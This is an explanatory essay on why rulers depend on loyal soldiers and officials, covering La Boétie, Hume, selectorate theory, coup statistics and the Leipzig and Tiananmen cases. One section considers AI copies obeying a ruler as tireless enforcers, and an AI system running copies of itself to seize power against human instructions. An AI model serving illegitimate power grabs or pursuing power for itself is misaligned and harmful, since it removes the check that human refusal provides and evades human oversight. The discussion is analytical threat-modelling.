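# Rulers' dependence on loyal enforcers, and whether obedient AI copies would remove it

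## Why can no ruler govern alone?

Nobody can coerce a whole society alone. Even an absolute ruler relies on enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, secret police and officials who carry out his coercive orders. Enforcers can refuse, leave or turn their weapons on him, so he has to keep them willing, and that limits what he can order. Political writers have discussed this limit since at least the sixteenth century. It matters again because artificial intelligence might take over much of the enforcers' work and may have no reason to refuse orders.

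A ruler has too little time and strength to control a country by himself. If he gave each person in a country of ten million one minute of his attention, reaching everyone once would take him nineteen years without sleep. He can't read all their letters or stand at all their doors, and almost any two of them could overpower him. His power over them consists of a large number of people doing as he tells them and making the rest do it too.

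### La Boétie's chain and Hume's guards

Étienne de la Boétie gave the classic statement of the puzzle in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1550 (English translation by Harry Kurz, 1942). He asks why a million people serve one man who is often weaker than any of them. He points out that the tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on some of his subjects to spy on the others and beat them. La Boétie concludes that people don't need to fight a tyrant. If they stop supporting him, he will fall under his own weight, like a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

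Subjects could easily bring down a ruler if they all stopped obeying together, but anyone who stops alone risks arrest by those who still obey. Many also don't want to stop, as the third part of La Boétie's *Discourse* explains. Five or six men have influence over the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred more profit under them, and those six hundred keep six thousand, whom they put in charge of provinces or finances. The six thousand do so much harm in these posts that they could neither last nor escape the law without protection from above. Below them are a hundred thousand others, then millions, each with some gain to lose. La Boétie's figures are rhetorical, but the mechanism is clear. Each person obeys the one above, who pays and protects him, and buys obedience from those below in the same way.

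La Boétie thinks little of the palace guard. Its archers keep out poorly dressed, unarmed people but do nothing against a well-armed plotter. He claims, without giving a count, that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. Emperors were also in danger from their favourites, and Domitian, Commodus and Caracalla were all killed by people close to them. La Boétie's explanation is that a tyrant's intimates see better than anyone how little his affection protects them, and come to fear his power more than they trust his moods.

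Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume took up the same puzzle in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argues that force is always on the side of the governed, so the governors have only opinion to support them. One sort of opinion is the belief that the government is useful and that no other would easily do better. The other is the belief that these people are entitled to rule, and owners to their property. Even despots depend on such beliefs. The sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks (soldiers of slave origin) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion".

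Hume argues that fear and reward cannot explain a ruler's authority over his guards, because both presuppose it. One man can overpower only a few others by his own strength. Anyone who fears a tyrant therefore fears the people who would carry out his orders, because he presumes that they will obey. A guard may stay at his post only because he expects the other guards to stay at theirs. Similarly, a man who serves for reward assumes that the ruler will still be able to grant it.

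La Boétie and Hume both think a ruler's strength comes from other people's support, but they disagree about why people keep giving it. La Boétie thinks ordinary people submit largely out of habit, because those born under a tyrant take his rule to be natural, while the tyrant's circle submits for profit. Hume comes close to reversing this. He thinks force can control ordinary subjects, and that the armed guards are the one group even a despot must persuade. La Boétie treats those guards as ceremonial. Hume also gives less weight to particular rewards, which motivate La Boétie's whole chain of supporters, because he thinks they work only once a ruler has authority.

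The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A share of the plunder keeps a guard loyal only while he believes the ruler will remain in power to pay it, and a guard who goes unpaid for long may also start to doubt the ruler's right to rule. Selectorate theory, a modern model of how rulers pay for the support they need, develops La Boétie's account.

Neither account is very reassuring for ordinary people. If a ruler can force his subjects to obey and has to persuade only his guards, then only the guards can check him. That protects everyone else only when the guards have their own reasons to hold back.

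### What a ruler needs, and how people withhold it

A ruler depends on other people for armed force, administration, revenue and elite support, and he can be secure in one and vulnerable in another. For administration, he needs people who keep the registers, run the provinces and tell him what is going on. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, observed that even a totalitarian ruler whose chief instrument is torture needs a secret police and its informers. Without revenue, a ruler can pay neither soldiers nor clerks. He also needs the support of the ministers, generals, party leaders or rich families who might otherwise agree on another ruler.

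A ruler who controls one of these does not necessarily control the others. In a second essay, *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume contrasts two monarchs of his day. The sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack the lives and fortunes of individuals.

A legal right to command does not guarantee obedience either. During the French student rebellion of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders. Arendt argues that he went there for their support and made concessions to get it. He would not have needed to go if commands had been enough. She makes a similar point about slavery. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, and she argues that the masters stayed in control through their solidarity rather than superior weapons.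 She cites Xenophon's remark that Greek citizens served as one another's bodyguards against their slaves.

Enforcers or backers defect when they withdraw what the ruler needs, and some kinds of defection endanger him more than others. An enforcer who refuses stays at his post but does not carry out the order, like a soldier who will not fire on a crowd. A deserter leaves, often with his rifle. Others change sides, as in Arendt's example of the Hungarian revolution of 1956, when weapons passed to the rebels within a few hours. A coup goes further still, because people inside the state try to remove the ruler illegally, usually with armed force. A refusal may disrupt only one operation, and it takes a great many refusals to bring him down. A coup needs far fewer people, provided they are close enough to him. Macrinus, who commanded Caracalla's guard, needed only a handful of helpers to have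 him killed.

Officials can also fail a ruler without defecting, by obeying late and badly and reporting whatever their superior hopes to hear. Enough officials like this can ruin a government. La Boétie noticed how heavily a tyrant relies on the opposite quality in his favourites. A peasant only has to do what he is told, but the favourites must guess the tyrant's wishes and exhaust themselves serving them. Terror can make people follow orders while destroying this kind of eager service. Of the many explanations for why Stalin's own functionaries wound down his system, Arendt found it most convincing that they saw more terror would protect them well enough against an uprising but would paralyse the whole country. This is a conjecture about their motives.

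### If machines did the enforcers' work

Arendt argues that better weapons do not free a ruler from dependence on enforcers. In her view, governments have always been so much better armed than rebels with beer bottles and Molotov cocktails that technical improvements make hardly any difference, and their advantage lasts only as long as the army and the police are prepared to use the weapons. She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor altogether and might let one man at a push button destroy anyone he pleased. Her earlier magazine version of the argument, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), includes a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which has still not happened more than half a century later.

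Even with such robots, Arendt's man at the button would depend on people to build, program and repair them. Roger Berkowitz concedes this in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013), an essay on military drones. He doubts that these people would restrain a ruler much, because an electrician or a programmer can justify his job to himself far more easily than a secret policeman can. That is plausible, though he offers no evidence for it. Governing also takes more than the power to kill, since a ruler still has to collect taxes and find out who is plotting against him.

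Artificial intelligence extends the question beyond soldiers because it could, in principle, also do the work of clerks and informers.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on text, images or other data, not by writing instructions for each situation. A language model takes in text and produces text. If it has access to software or machinery, it can also act, for example by sending a letter, moving money or steering a vehicle. An AI system that acts in this way is called an agent.

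A copy is one running instance of a model. The model's parameters are stored in a computer file, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies at once as his computers allow. All the copies share the same parameters, so they begin with the same abilities and dispositions. Their dispositions come from a single training process, whereas the recruits in an army have each had a different upbringing. Each copy can still receive its own instructions and information, so one could be checking tax returns while another reads intercepted mail, with neither given any information about the other.

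A principal is a person or body whose instructions an agent, human or AI, should follow. An agent can have several. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the users of those products. The models should trust them roughly in that order, but obey none of them unconditionally.

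A copy of Claude can also be a principal. When it directs other copies, they treat it as their operator or user, while it treats whatever they send back as information, not instructions. This chain of command roughly resembles La Boétie's, with orders passing down through several levels, except that none of the copies needs a share of the plunder.

The argument that AI would remove this limit on power depends on two assumptions, both open to doubt: that machines can do the enforcers' work, and that they have no interests of their own. If both hold, neither of the older explanations gives the ruler much reason to worry. La Boétie's tyrant has to share his takings, but a copy without interests would not ask for a share. Hume's despot has to keep his guards persuaded, but a copy that simply follows its principal has no opinion that he must win over. Anthropic warns that the need for many people's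 cooperation has been a "natural check" on illegitimate power, and that advanced AI could remove it.

The claim also comes in two forms. In one, a human ruler uses AI agents as his enforcers. Whether that ends his reliance on others depends on how reliably the AI copies obey him and which people he still needs. In the other, an AI system seeks power for itself, and its copies pursue its goals regardless of human instructions. Such a system could run more copies of itself instead of recruiting its first helpers from among people who might betray it, but it would need those copies to work together.

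Evidence for one form of this threat can count against the other. If an experiment showed that AI copies always follow human instructions, a ruler with AI enforcers would look more dangerous, and an AI system trying to rule for itself would look less likely.

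## How do rulers buy the loyalty they need?

La Boétie thought each person in the tyrant's chain obeyed for a share of the plunder, but he didn't work out how large the shares had to be. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith did so around the turn of this century with selectorate theory, a mathematical model of how rulers stay in power. In their model, a ruler gives his supporters just enough that none of them would gain by backing a rival. That can be very little if he needs few supporters and has many people to choose them from.

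### Whose support counts

The selectorate is everyone who could become part of the group that keeps a ruler in power. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support he needs. In selectorate theory, S is the size of the selectorate and W is the size of the winning coalition.

In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, but elsewhere it can be hard to identify. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives some examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope had the power to choose his successor. In the Soviet Union nearly every citizen belonged to the selectorate, because almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. The leadership could therefore easily replace a disloyal colleague. All adults could vote in Saddam Hussein's Iraq too, but to stay in power he needed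 only the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

A ruler rewards people with private goods and public goods. Private goods, which include monopolies, bribes and protection from the law, go only to those he chooses. Public goods, such as national defence and public health, benefit everyone, including his opponents.

The best mix of private rewards and public goods depends on how many supporters the ruler needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a ruler with $1,000, enough for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. If he needs a hundred, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two are worth the same. A ruler who needs many supporters therefore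 provides public goods even if he cares only about keeping his job.

### What a challenger can offer

In each round of the model, the ruler proposes how he will spend the budget, a challenger makes a counter-offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between them. The challenger wins if he leaves the ruler with fewer than W supporters and gathers at least W of his own. Since the ruler keeps exactly W supporters, the challenger has to lure away only one. He can fill his other places with people the ruler has left out, who have nothing to lose. He picks the supporter least attached to the ruler and offers to spend the whole budget on his new coalition.

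The ruler can defeat this offer without matching it, because the challenger can't make a believable promise about later rounds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that each member of the selectorate feels some personal attachment to each candidate, perhaps from friendship or shared ideology. Everyone knows who is attached to the present ruler, but nobody learns who is attached to the challenger until he takes office. He will then rebuild his coalition from those people, because they are the easiest to keep, so someone who helped him into power may get one large payment and nothing more.

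Before the challenger takes office, a defector cannot be sure of a lasting place among the new ruler's supporters. His chance is W/S, a ratio called the loyalty norm, where W is the number of supporters the new ruler will need and S is the number of people he can choose from. If the new ruler will need ten people and can choose from a thousand, the defector has one chance in a hundred. The present ruler's supporters already have their places, so he can keep them with much smaller payments than the challenger offers.

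### A worked example

A simplified version of the model leaves out public goods and personal attachments. The ruler has a budget R in each period and pays z to each of his W supporters. People value later payments less than immediate ones. If the discount factor d is 0.9, a payment of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today. For a supporter who stays, the payments are worth z + dz + d²z + …, which equals z/(1 − d).

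A challenger offers R/W once. After that, a defector keeps a place with probability W/S, and the new ruler pays him z per period, as the old one did. The supporter stays if

z/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (d/(1 − d)) × (W/S) × z

The ruler pays no more than he has to, so the two sides are equal. His total bill in each period is then

Wz = (1 − d)R/(1 − dW/S)

For a budget of 100, a coalition of ten and a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

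| Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a place (W/S) | Pay per supporter | Ruler's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 1.82 | 18.2 |
| 10 | certain | 10 | 100 |

With a selectorate of 1,000, the challenger offers each of his backers a single payment of 10, about ten times what the ruler pays in a period. A supporter who stays with the ruler can expect payments worth about 10.1 in today's terms. Defecting is worth about the same, because the supporter gets 10 now and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a lasting place, which is worth 0.1. The ruler therefore keeps his supporters' loyalty and still has nearly nine-tenths of his budget left.

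When the selectorate shrinks to 20, the defector has a 50% chance of a place under the new ruler. That chance is worth about 8.2 to him, on top of the 10 he receives immediately, so the current ruler has to pay each supporter almost twice as much as before.

If the selectorate has only ten members, a challenger who takes power will need all of them. A defector therefore risks nothing, because he can take the challenger's offer of 10 and keep the same pay afterward. The incumbent has to match the challenger's full offer in every period, which leaves no money for himself.

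Even if a defector had no chance of a lasting place, the ruler would still have to pay (1 − d)R, which is 10 here, to compensate his supporters for turning down the lump sum. Rulers benefit from patient supporters because this minimum falls as patience rises. If d were 0.5, the bill with a selectorate of 1,000 would rise from 10.1 to about 50, because supporters would care much more about the money on offer today.

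The published model gives the same formula if we ignore public goods and attachments and assume that people value money in proportion to its amount. However, its formula for holding a full coalition applies only when W is at most (S + 1)/2, which excludes the last row of the table. If a challenger needs all ten members of the selectorate, the ruler can block him by keeping one of them, which costs the ruler about 1.1 under the published rules. The bill of 100 requires a different rule, under which the ruler falls as soon as any one of his ten supporters leaves.

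In the full model, public goods weaken loyalty because a supporter who loses his place in the coalition still enjoys them. A large coalition therefore makes loyalty more expensive for the ruler, both because a defector has a better chance of a place with the next ruler and because a supporter who is left out loses less.

### What rulers and supporters want

A ruler does best with a small coalition and a very large selectorate, which in practice means a dictatorship where every adult can vote in rigged elections. Almost everyone then has a slight chance of joining the coalition, so the ruler can easily replace any supporter. His supporters would prefer a small selectorate, as in a monarchy or a military junta, because a new ruler would then probably need them too. People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want the coalition to be large.

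Adding people to a small coalition of supporters dilutes each member's share. Beyond a certain size, though, expansion forces the ruler to spend so much more on the coalition that existing members gain, so supporters don't always want to keep their group small. Members do worst in coalitions of middling size. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that this makes regimes with middling coalitions unstable, since members may support either reforms that enlarge the coalition or a purge they expect to survive. They also find that rulers tend to shrink their coalitions when insiders are the greater threat and to enlarge them when a popular revolt is.

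Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect loyalty to weaken when supporters think the ruler is seriously ill, because a ruler who may soon die can't be relied on to keep making private payments.

### Can supporters trust the ruler?

The basic model assumes that the ruler will keep his promises but that the challenger may not. Whoever wins a round pays what he offered. A real ruler could promise his generals a fortune during a crisis and then refuse to pay once it had passed.

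The economist Roger Myerson argued in 2008 that a ruler must also make his promises to supporters believable. This is difficult for an absolute ruler because nobody above him can force him to keep them. His supporters can do so only if they would abandon him for cheating any one of them, which requires them to know how he treats the others and to be able to act together. But this power would also let them overthrow a ruler who has kept his promises. If a ruler makes himself completely safe from his supporters, they may therefore stop believing him.

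New rulers have a particular problem here, because they often replace the people who brought them to power. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers after his victory in 1959. Two had gone by the end of the year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, model this by assuming that a ruler learns only gradually whom he likes and trusts, because he tells all his supporters that he trusts them until the moment he replaces them, and they all try to please him.

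Suppose a new ruler likes half of his supporters and has a one-in-five chance in each period of recognising any supporter he doesn't like. By the paper's formula, a supporter's risk of losing his place is 10 per cent in the first period and about 2 per cent after ten periods. Those who remain can expect rewards for longer, so the ruler can pay them less and still be safer than before. They also become more willing to put down a revolt, so he has less need to keep the public content and shifts his spending from public goods to private ones.

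Paying supporters too much can also endanger a ruler. In a talk published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that supporters who receive more than they need to stay loyal should wonder why. The ruler may be unsure what their loyalty costs, but then he should cut their pay as he learns. If he doesn't, they may suspect that he is planning a purge, and plot a coup to prevent it. Bueno de Mesquita gave Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example of overpayment but offered no separate test of the idea that overpayment leads to purges.

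### The dispute over the evidence

Researchers can't usually count a winning coalition directly. The theory's original estimates of W and S came largely from Polity, a dataset that scores how democratic countries are. The measure of W had only five possible values, and the measure of S had three. Among the most and least democratic countries, the early measure of W correlated almost perfectly with the democracy score (0.9995), but the correlation was weaker for the countries in between (0.63). This made it hard to separate any effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy in general.

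*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) claimed to have separated them. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, political scientists at the University of Rochester, disagreed and re-estimated the book's main results in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008). One of these results concerned government spending, which should be higher where rulers need large coalitions. The test used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor when the others stay the same. This estimate is called the factor's coefficient.

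The book reported a coefficient of 2.32 on W, the measure of coalition size, from 2,373 observations. Spending as a share of national income was therefore about 2.3 percentage points higher with the largest coalitions than with the smallest. When Clarke and Stone used democracy and income as ordinary controls, the coefficient became −4.47, so larger coalitions went with lower spending, the opposite of the theory's prediction. This result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

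Clarke and Stone objected to how the book controlled for democracy. The book first calculated how much of each country's democracy score could be predicted from W and S, then put only the unpredicted remainder, called the residual, into the spending regression. This residual is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common. Clarke and Stone proved that the coefficient on W is exactly what it would be if democracy were left out. The book treated income the same way.

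They showed the size of the error in a regression on national savings, where the book's coefficient on W was 12.64. Larger coalitions went with more democracy and higher incomes, and the method attributed the effects of both to W:

- For democracy, the error was 1.01 × −7.74, or about −7.82.
- For income, it was 3.69 × 6.24, or about 23.04.

Together these come to 15.22, and subtracting them from 12.64 leaves −2.58.

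Clarke and Stone checked 70 coefficients in this way. Of these, 28 were no longer significant, and another five were significant but had the opposite sign. The book's method exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70 cases. For example, the book reported that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, which overstated the difference more than fourfold.

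Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2006), a longer draft of the critique, also covers economic growth. In the book's example, two countries both start with an income of $2,000 a head. After a century, the one with a large coalition reaches $23,627, while the other stays at $2,000. The growth advantage behind this example disappears in the corrected regression.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without that method, controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size (W) had a significant effect, as predicted, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did.

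The two sides disagree partly about what to hold constant, a choice that can decide the result when the measures are this crude. Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole democracy score, which also supplies much of the measure of coalition size (W). If a large coalition is one of the things that make a country democratic, controlling for democracy could remove part of the effect they were testing for. Morrow and colleagues controlled only for what they considered separate from W, so some of the benefits they attributed to coalition size could come from, say, a free press.

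The loyalty norm has even less support from these tests. In the book's data, W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so the regressions cannot show whether rulers behave differently because they have many supporters to satisfy or because those supporters could safely defect. When Clarke and Stone tried another measure of W/S, based on work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell, two results supported the theory, ten significant results contradicted it, and 17 were inconclusive.

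### Newer measures of coalition size

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith proposed a new measure in 2022 that scores each country from 0 to 1. Melnick and colleagues used it to study 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, comparing each country with itself over time. They measured what rulers provided using expert ratings of corruption, freedom of assembly and equal access to public services.

Total rewards were higher by about one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values are spread, when the score rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Equal access to public services, the measure of public goods, rose by about two-fifths of a standard deviation. Freedom of assembly rose by 1.2, while the share of private goods fell by about a quarter.

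A ruler's time in office mattered much less. Between his first year and his tenth, total rewards fell by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation and freedom of assembly by about 20 per cent. Corruption made up a growing share of the rewards, and torture became more common. The model of gradual learning predicts the direction of these changes.

Some of these results did not hold up when Melnick and colleagues compared each ruler only with himself. Freedom of assembly and torture still changed significantly over time, but the other effects of tenure were not significant. Government spending on health, education and defence moved in the predicted direction, but not significantly. They warn that spending is a poor measure of public goods, since an education budget can pay for elite children to study abroad.

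The new measure doesn't settle the argument with Clarke and Stone either, because Melnick and colleagues got similar results when they replaced coalition size with the Polity democracy score. The study is therefore good evidence that rulers who answer to more people provide more for the public, but weaker evidence that coalition size, apart from the rest of democracy, is the cause.

### Which supporters hold the weapons?

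Selectorate theory explains why a supporter may stay loyal for modest pay, but it largely leaves out how much damage he could do by defecting. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, as a stated simplification, that every member of the selectorate counts equally towards a winning coalition. Their examples of winning coalitions include armed forces, such as Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard and the Force Publique, which enforced King Leopold's rule in the Congo. In the basic model, though, the commander of such a force is worth no more to the ruler than a loyal tax official.

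In the worked example with a selectorate of 1,000, each supporter receives about 1 per period while the ruler keeps almost 90. A tax official compares his pay with what a challenger would give him, but a commander whose tanks surround the palace can compare his with what the ruler keeps. He might take the 90 for himself, and the small ratio of winning coalition to selectorate (W/S) that keeps the official loyal would do little to restrain him.

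He may also be harder to replace than the size of the selectorate suggests. A dictatorship's selectorate may include millions of people, but few of them can command an armoured division, and even fewer already have the trust of its officers.

Supporters in the basic model also never have to carry out an order, since they only choose between two rulers. Melnick and colleagues let the coalition decide whether to suppress a revolt, but in their model suppression burdens every member equally. In a real uprising, a minister can support suppression from his office while a conscript has to decide whether to fire on the crowd. The minister's pay may keep him loyal without giving the conscript any reason to fire.

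## When do soldiers and officials abandon a ruler?

Dictators lose power to their own officers and colleagues far more often than to crowds. Roughly two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 left office by non-constitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, could establish how 303 of these rulers fell:

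| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses the word "coup" for any forced removal by insiders, with or without soldiers. The term therefore covers both Leonid Brezhnev replacing Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and officers overthrowing Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. But the table also understates soldiers' influence, because an uprising may succeed only once they stop resisting it. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowd in Bucharest. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

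Some dictators become safe from their own inner circle. Allies who are thinking of rebelling can't be sure of success, so a ruler can often take a little more power without provoking them. If he gets away with this several times, they become too weak to stop him. Svolik calls such rulers "established autocrats" and expects them to be rare. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached this position without the help of machines. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and a popular uprising brought down Qaddafi.

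### How often coups succeed

Svolik's table covers only rulers who fell, so it can't show how many coup attempts failed. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) started a dataset of successful and failed coups, which they still update. They count only overt attempts, and treat a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Using these data, *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. That averages about one attempt per country every 25 years, but the risk varies widely between countries. Bolivia had 23 attempts. In Syria eight of 12 attempts succeeded, while in Venezuela all 13 failed.

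The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, also records plots that never became attempts. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. About half of the attempts succeeded, but that doesn't give every group of discontented officers an even chance, because officers presumably act when they think they can win, and nobody knows how many gave up before anyone noticed.

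Coups have become less common since the Cold War. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. But in the twelve months from February 2021, six succeeded and three failed. Naunihal Singh argues in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* that coups don't spread from one country to the next and that these countries were already at risk. According to Inkstick Media's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022), he points to their recent successful coups, their poverty, and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. He does think that international norms against coups have weakened. More coups have followed, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

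### When soldiers face a crowd

A coup needs officers willing to take power, but soldiers can also bring a ruler down by refusing to protect him from his subjects. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

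Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers' behavior to be part of the reason unarmed campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. A soldier has more cause to worry about the consequences of shooting unarmed people than of shooting insurgents. Defecting to an unarmed movement is also less risky, since armed rebels may kill him when he arrives. To test this, Stephan and Chenoweth recorded whether the security forces defected in each campaign. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders and left out ordinary desertion.

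Nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often when there were defections. The estimated odds ratio was 46.51, meaning that the odds of success against failure were that many times higher with defections. Stephan and Chenoweth describe this as making success 46 times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. Suppose that, without defections, campaigns succeed once for every four failures, a 20 per cent chance if partial successes are set aside. Multiplying those odds by 46.51 gives about 11.6 successes for each failure, or a 92 per cent chance. That is still a very large increase, but the chance of success is less than five times as high.

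For violent campaigns, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Nonviolent campaigns could also succeed without defection, which occurred in only 52 per cent of the successful ones. In several of the East European revolutions of 1989, civilian officials withdrew their support without any mass defection by the security forces. Defections were somewhat more common in nonviolent campaigns than in violent ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, so the study did not confirm that nonviolence wins soldiers over.

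The ratio of 46 is weak evidence that defections cause success. It comes from only 94 campaigns, and the list probably leaves out many that the authorities crushed before anyone noticed them. The larger problem is that Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so their data cannot distinguish soldiers who brought a ruler down from soldiers who left because he was already falling. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. If soldiers try to join the winning side, many will defect late, and some of the correlation will come from success causing defection.

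### Why each unit watches the others

In *Seizing power*, Singh argues that soldiers in a coup join whichever side seems likely to win. He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He rejects the ideas that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers. Both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so they avoid a civil war, and the losers usually surrender or flee. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They joined the likely winner to protect themselves and their men.

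Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Take two army units that must each back either the ruler or the plotters. If they choose different sides they fight, which is worth 0 to each. One unit's commander prefers the ruler. He values an outcome in which both units back the ruler at 3, and one in which both back the plotters at 2. If p is the chance that the other unit joins the plotters, he should join them too when

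2p > 3(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.6. He will help to overthrow a ruler he likes if he is at least moderately confident that the other unit will do so. If he liked the ruler three times as much, and valued the first outcome at 9, he would need to be about 82 per cent sure. His loyalty still counts, but what it does is raise the amount of evidence he needs.

For this reason the plotters' main task is to convince other officers that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". A general can summon his subordinates and tell them this, an option a captain lacks, and Singh finds that coups from the top of an army succeed more often than those from lower down. Plotters also try to seize the main radio station, which Singh thinks they should use to announce that the army supports them rather than to argue that their cause is just.

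Granovetter (1978) modelled how a riot spreads by giving each person a threshold, the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did. Someone with a threshold of zero starts the riot. The same idea applies to soldiers deciding whether to refuse an order to shoot.

Suppose a ruler has ten units. The first will refuse an order whatever the others do, the second will refuse once one other unit has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which will refuse only once nine have. When the first unit refuses, the second does too, then the third, and eventually all ten.

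Suppose the second unit's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others are unchanged. The first unit still refuses, but the second and third now both need to see two refusals, so the other nine units carry out the order. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so this army is almost as discontented as the one that collapsed, even though it looks solid.

Soldiers' beliefs about who has refused orders can matter as much as their discontent. In the army that collapsed, the ruler could have prevented the collapse by hiding the first refusal from the second unit. In the army that held, one false report could cause a collapse. If the others believe that two units have refused when only one has, the second and third units will refuse. That makes three real refusals, which is enough for the fourth, and the rest follow. Mutinies are therefore very hard to predict from soldiers' opinions,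 and a ruler who has never faced one can't conclude that his troops are loyal.

Some of Singh's conclusions are too strong. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) accepts the coordination theory but objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data start in 1950. In two earlier coups, officers' beliefs about legitimate authority decided what they expected of one another. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived, nobody believed this, because everyone knew how devoted the soldiers were to him. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers were beginning to side with the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Orbach also cites the Turkish coup of 2016, in which the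 plotters took over a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

These objections weaken the coordination theory only slightly, but they limit Singh's claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter. A commander who knows that most soldiers revere the ruler will expect them to stay loyal, so he will stay loyal too, even if he despises the ruler.

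### Leipzig, Beijing and Moscow

In autumn 1989, people in Leipzig, East Germany, were marching every Monday for political reform. On 9 October at least 70,000 came. The authorities had about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready, though some militiamen had not reported for duty. The city's hospitals had prepared for casualties. That afternoon three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other well-known citizens in an appeal for calm, which was broadcast over loudspeakers across the city centre. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. Krenz promised to ring back, but before he did, the local commanders told their forces to withdraw and to use force only in self-defence.

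Officials in Leipzig who had no clear order to shoot declined to take the responsibility themselves, and the crowd was far larger than they had expected. No unit mutinied, but the effect resembled that of a public refusal, because people across the country learned that they could march without being shot at. The next demonstration was much larger. The party leadership removed Erich Honecker, East Germany's ruler, nine days after the Leipzig march.

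The Chinese government had faced a similar decision four months earlier, when students and workers were occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused a spoken order to lead his troops into the city and enforce martial law. His superiors removed him and kept his refusal from the public, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went into Beijing under other officers, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers shot their way along the main avenue to the square. Estimates of how many people the army killed range from several hundred into the thousands.

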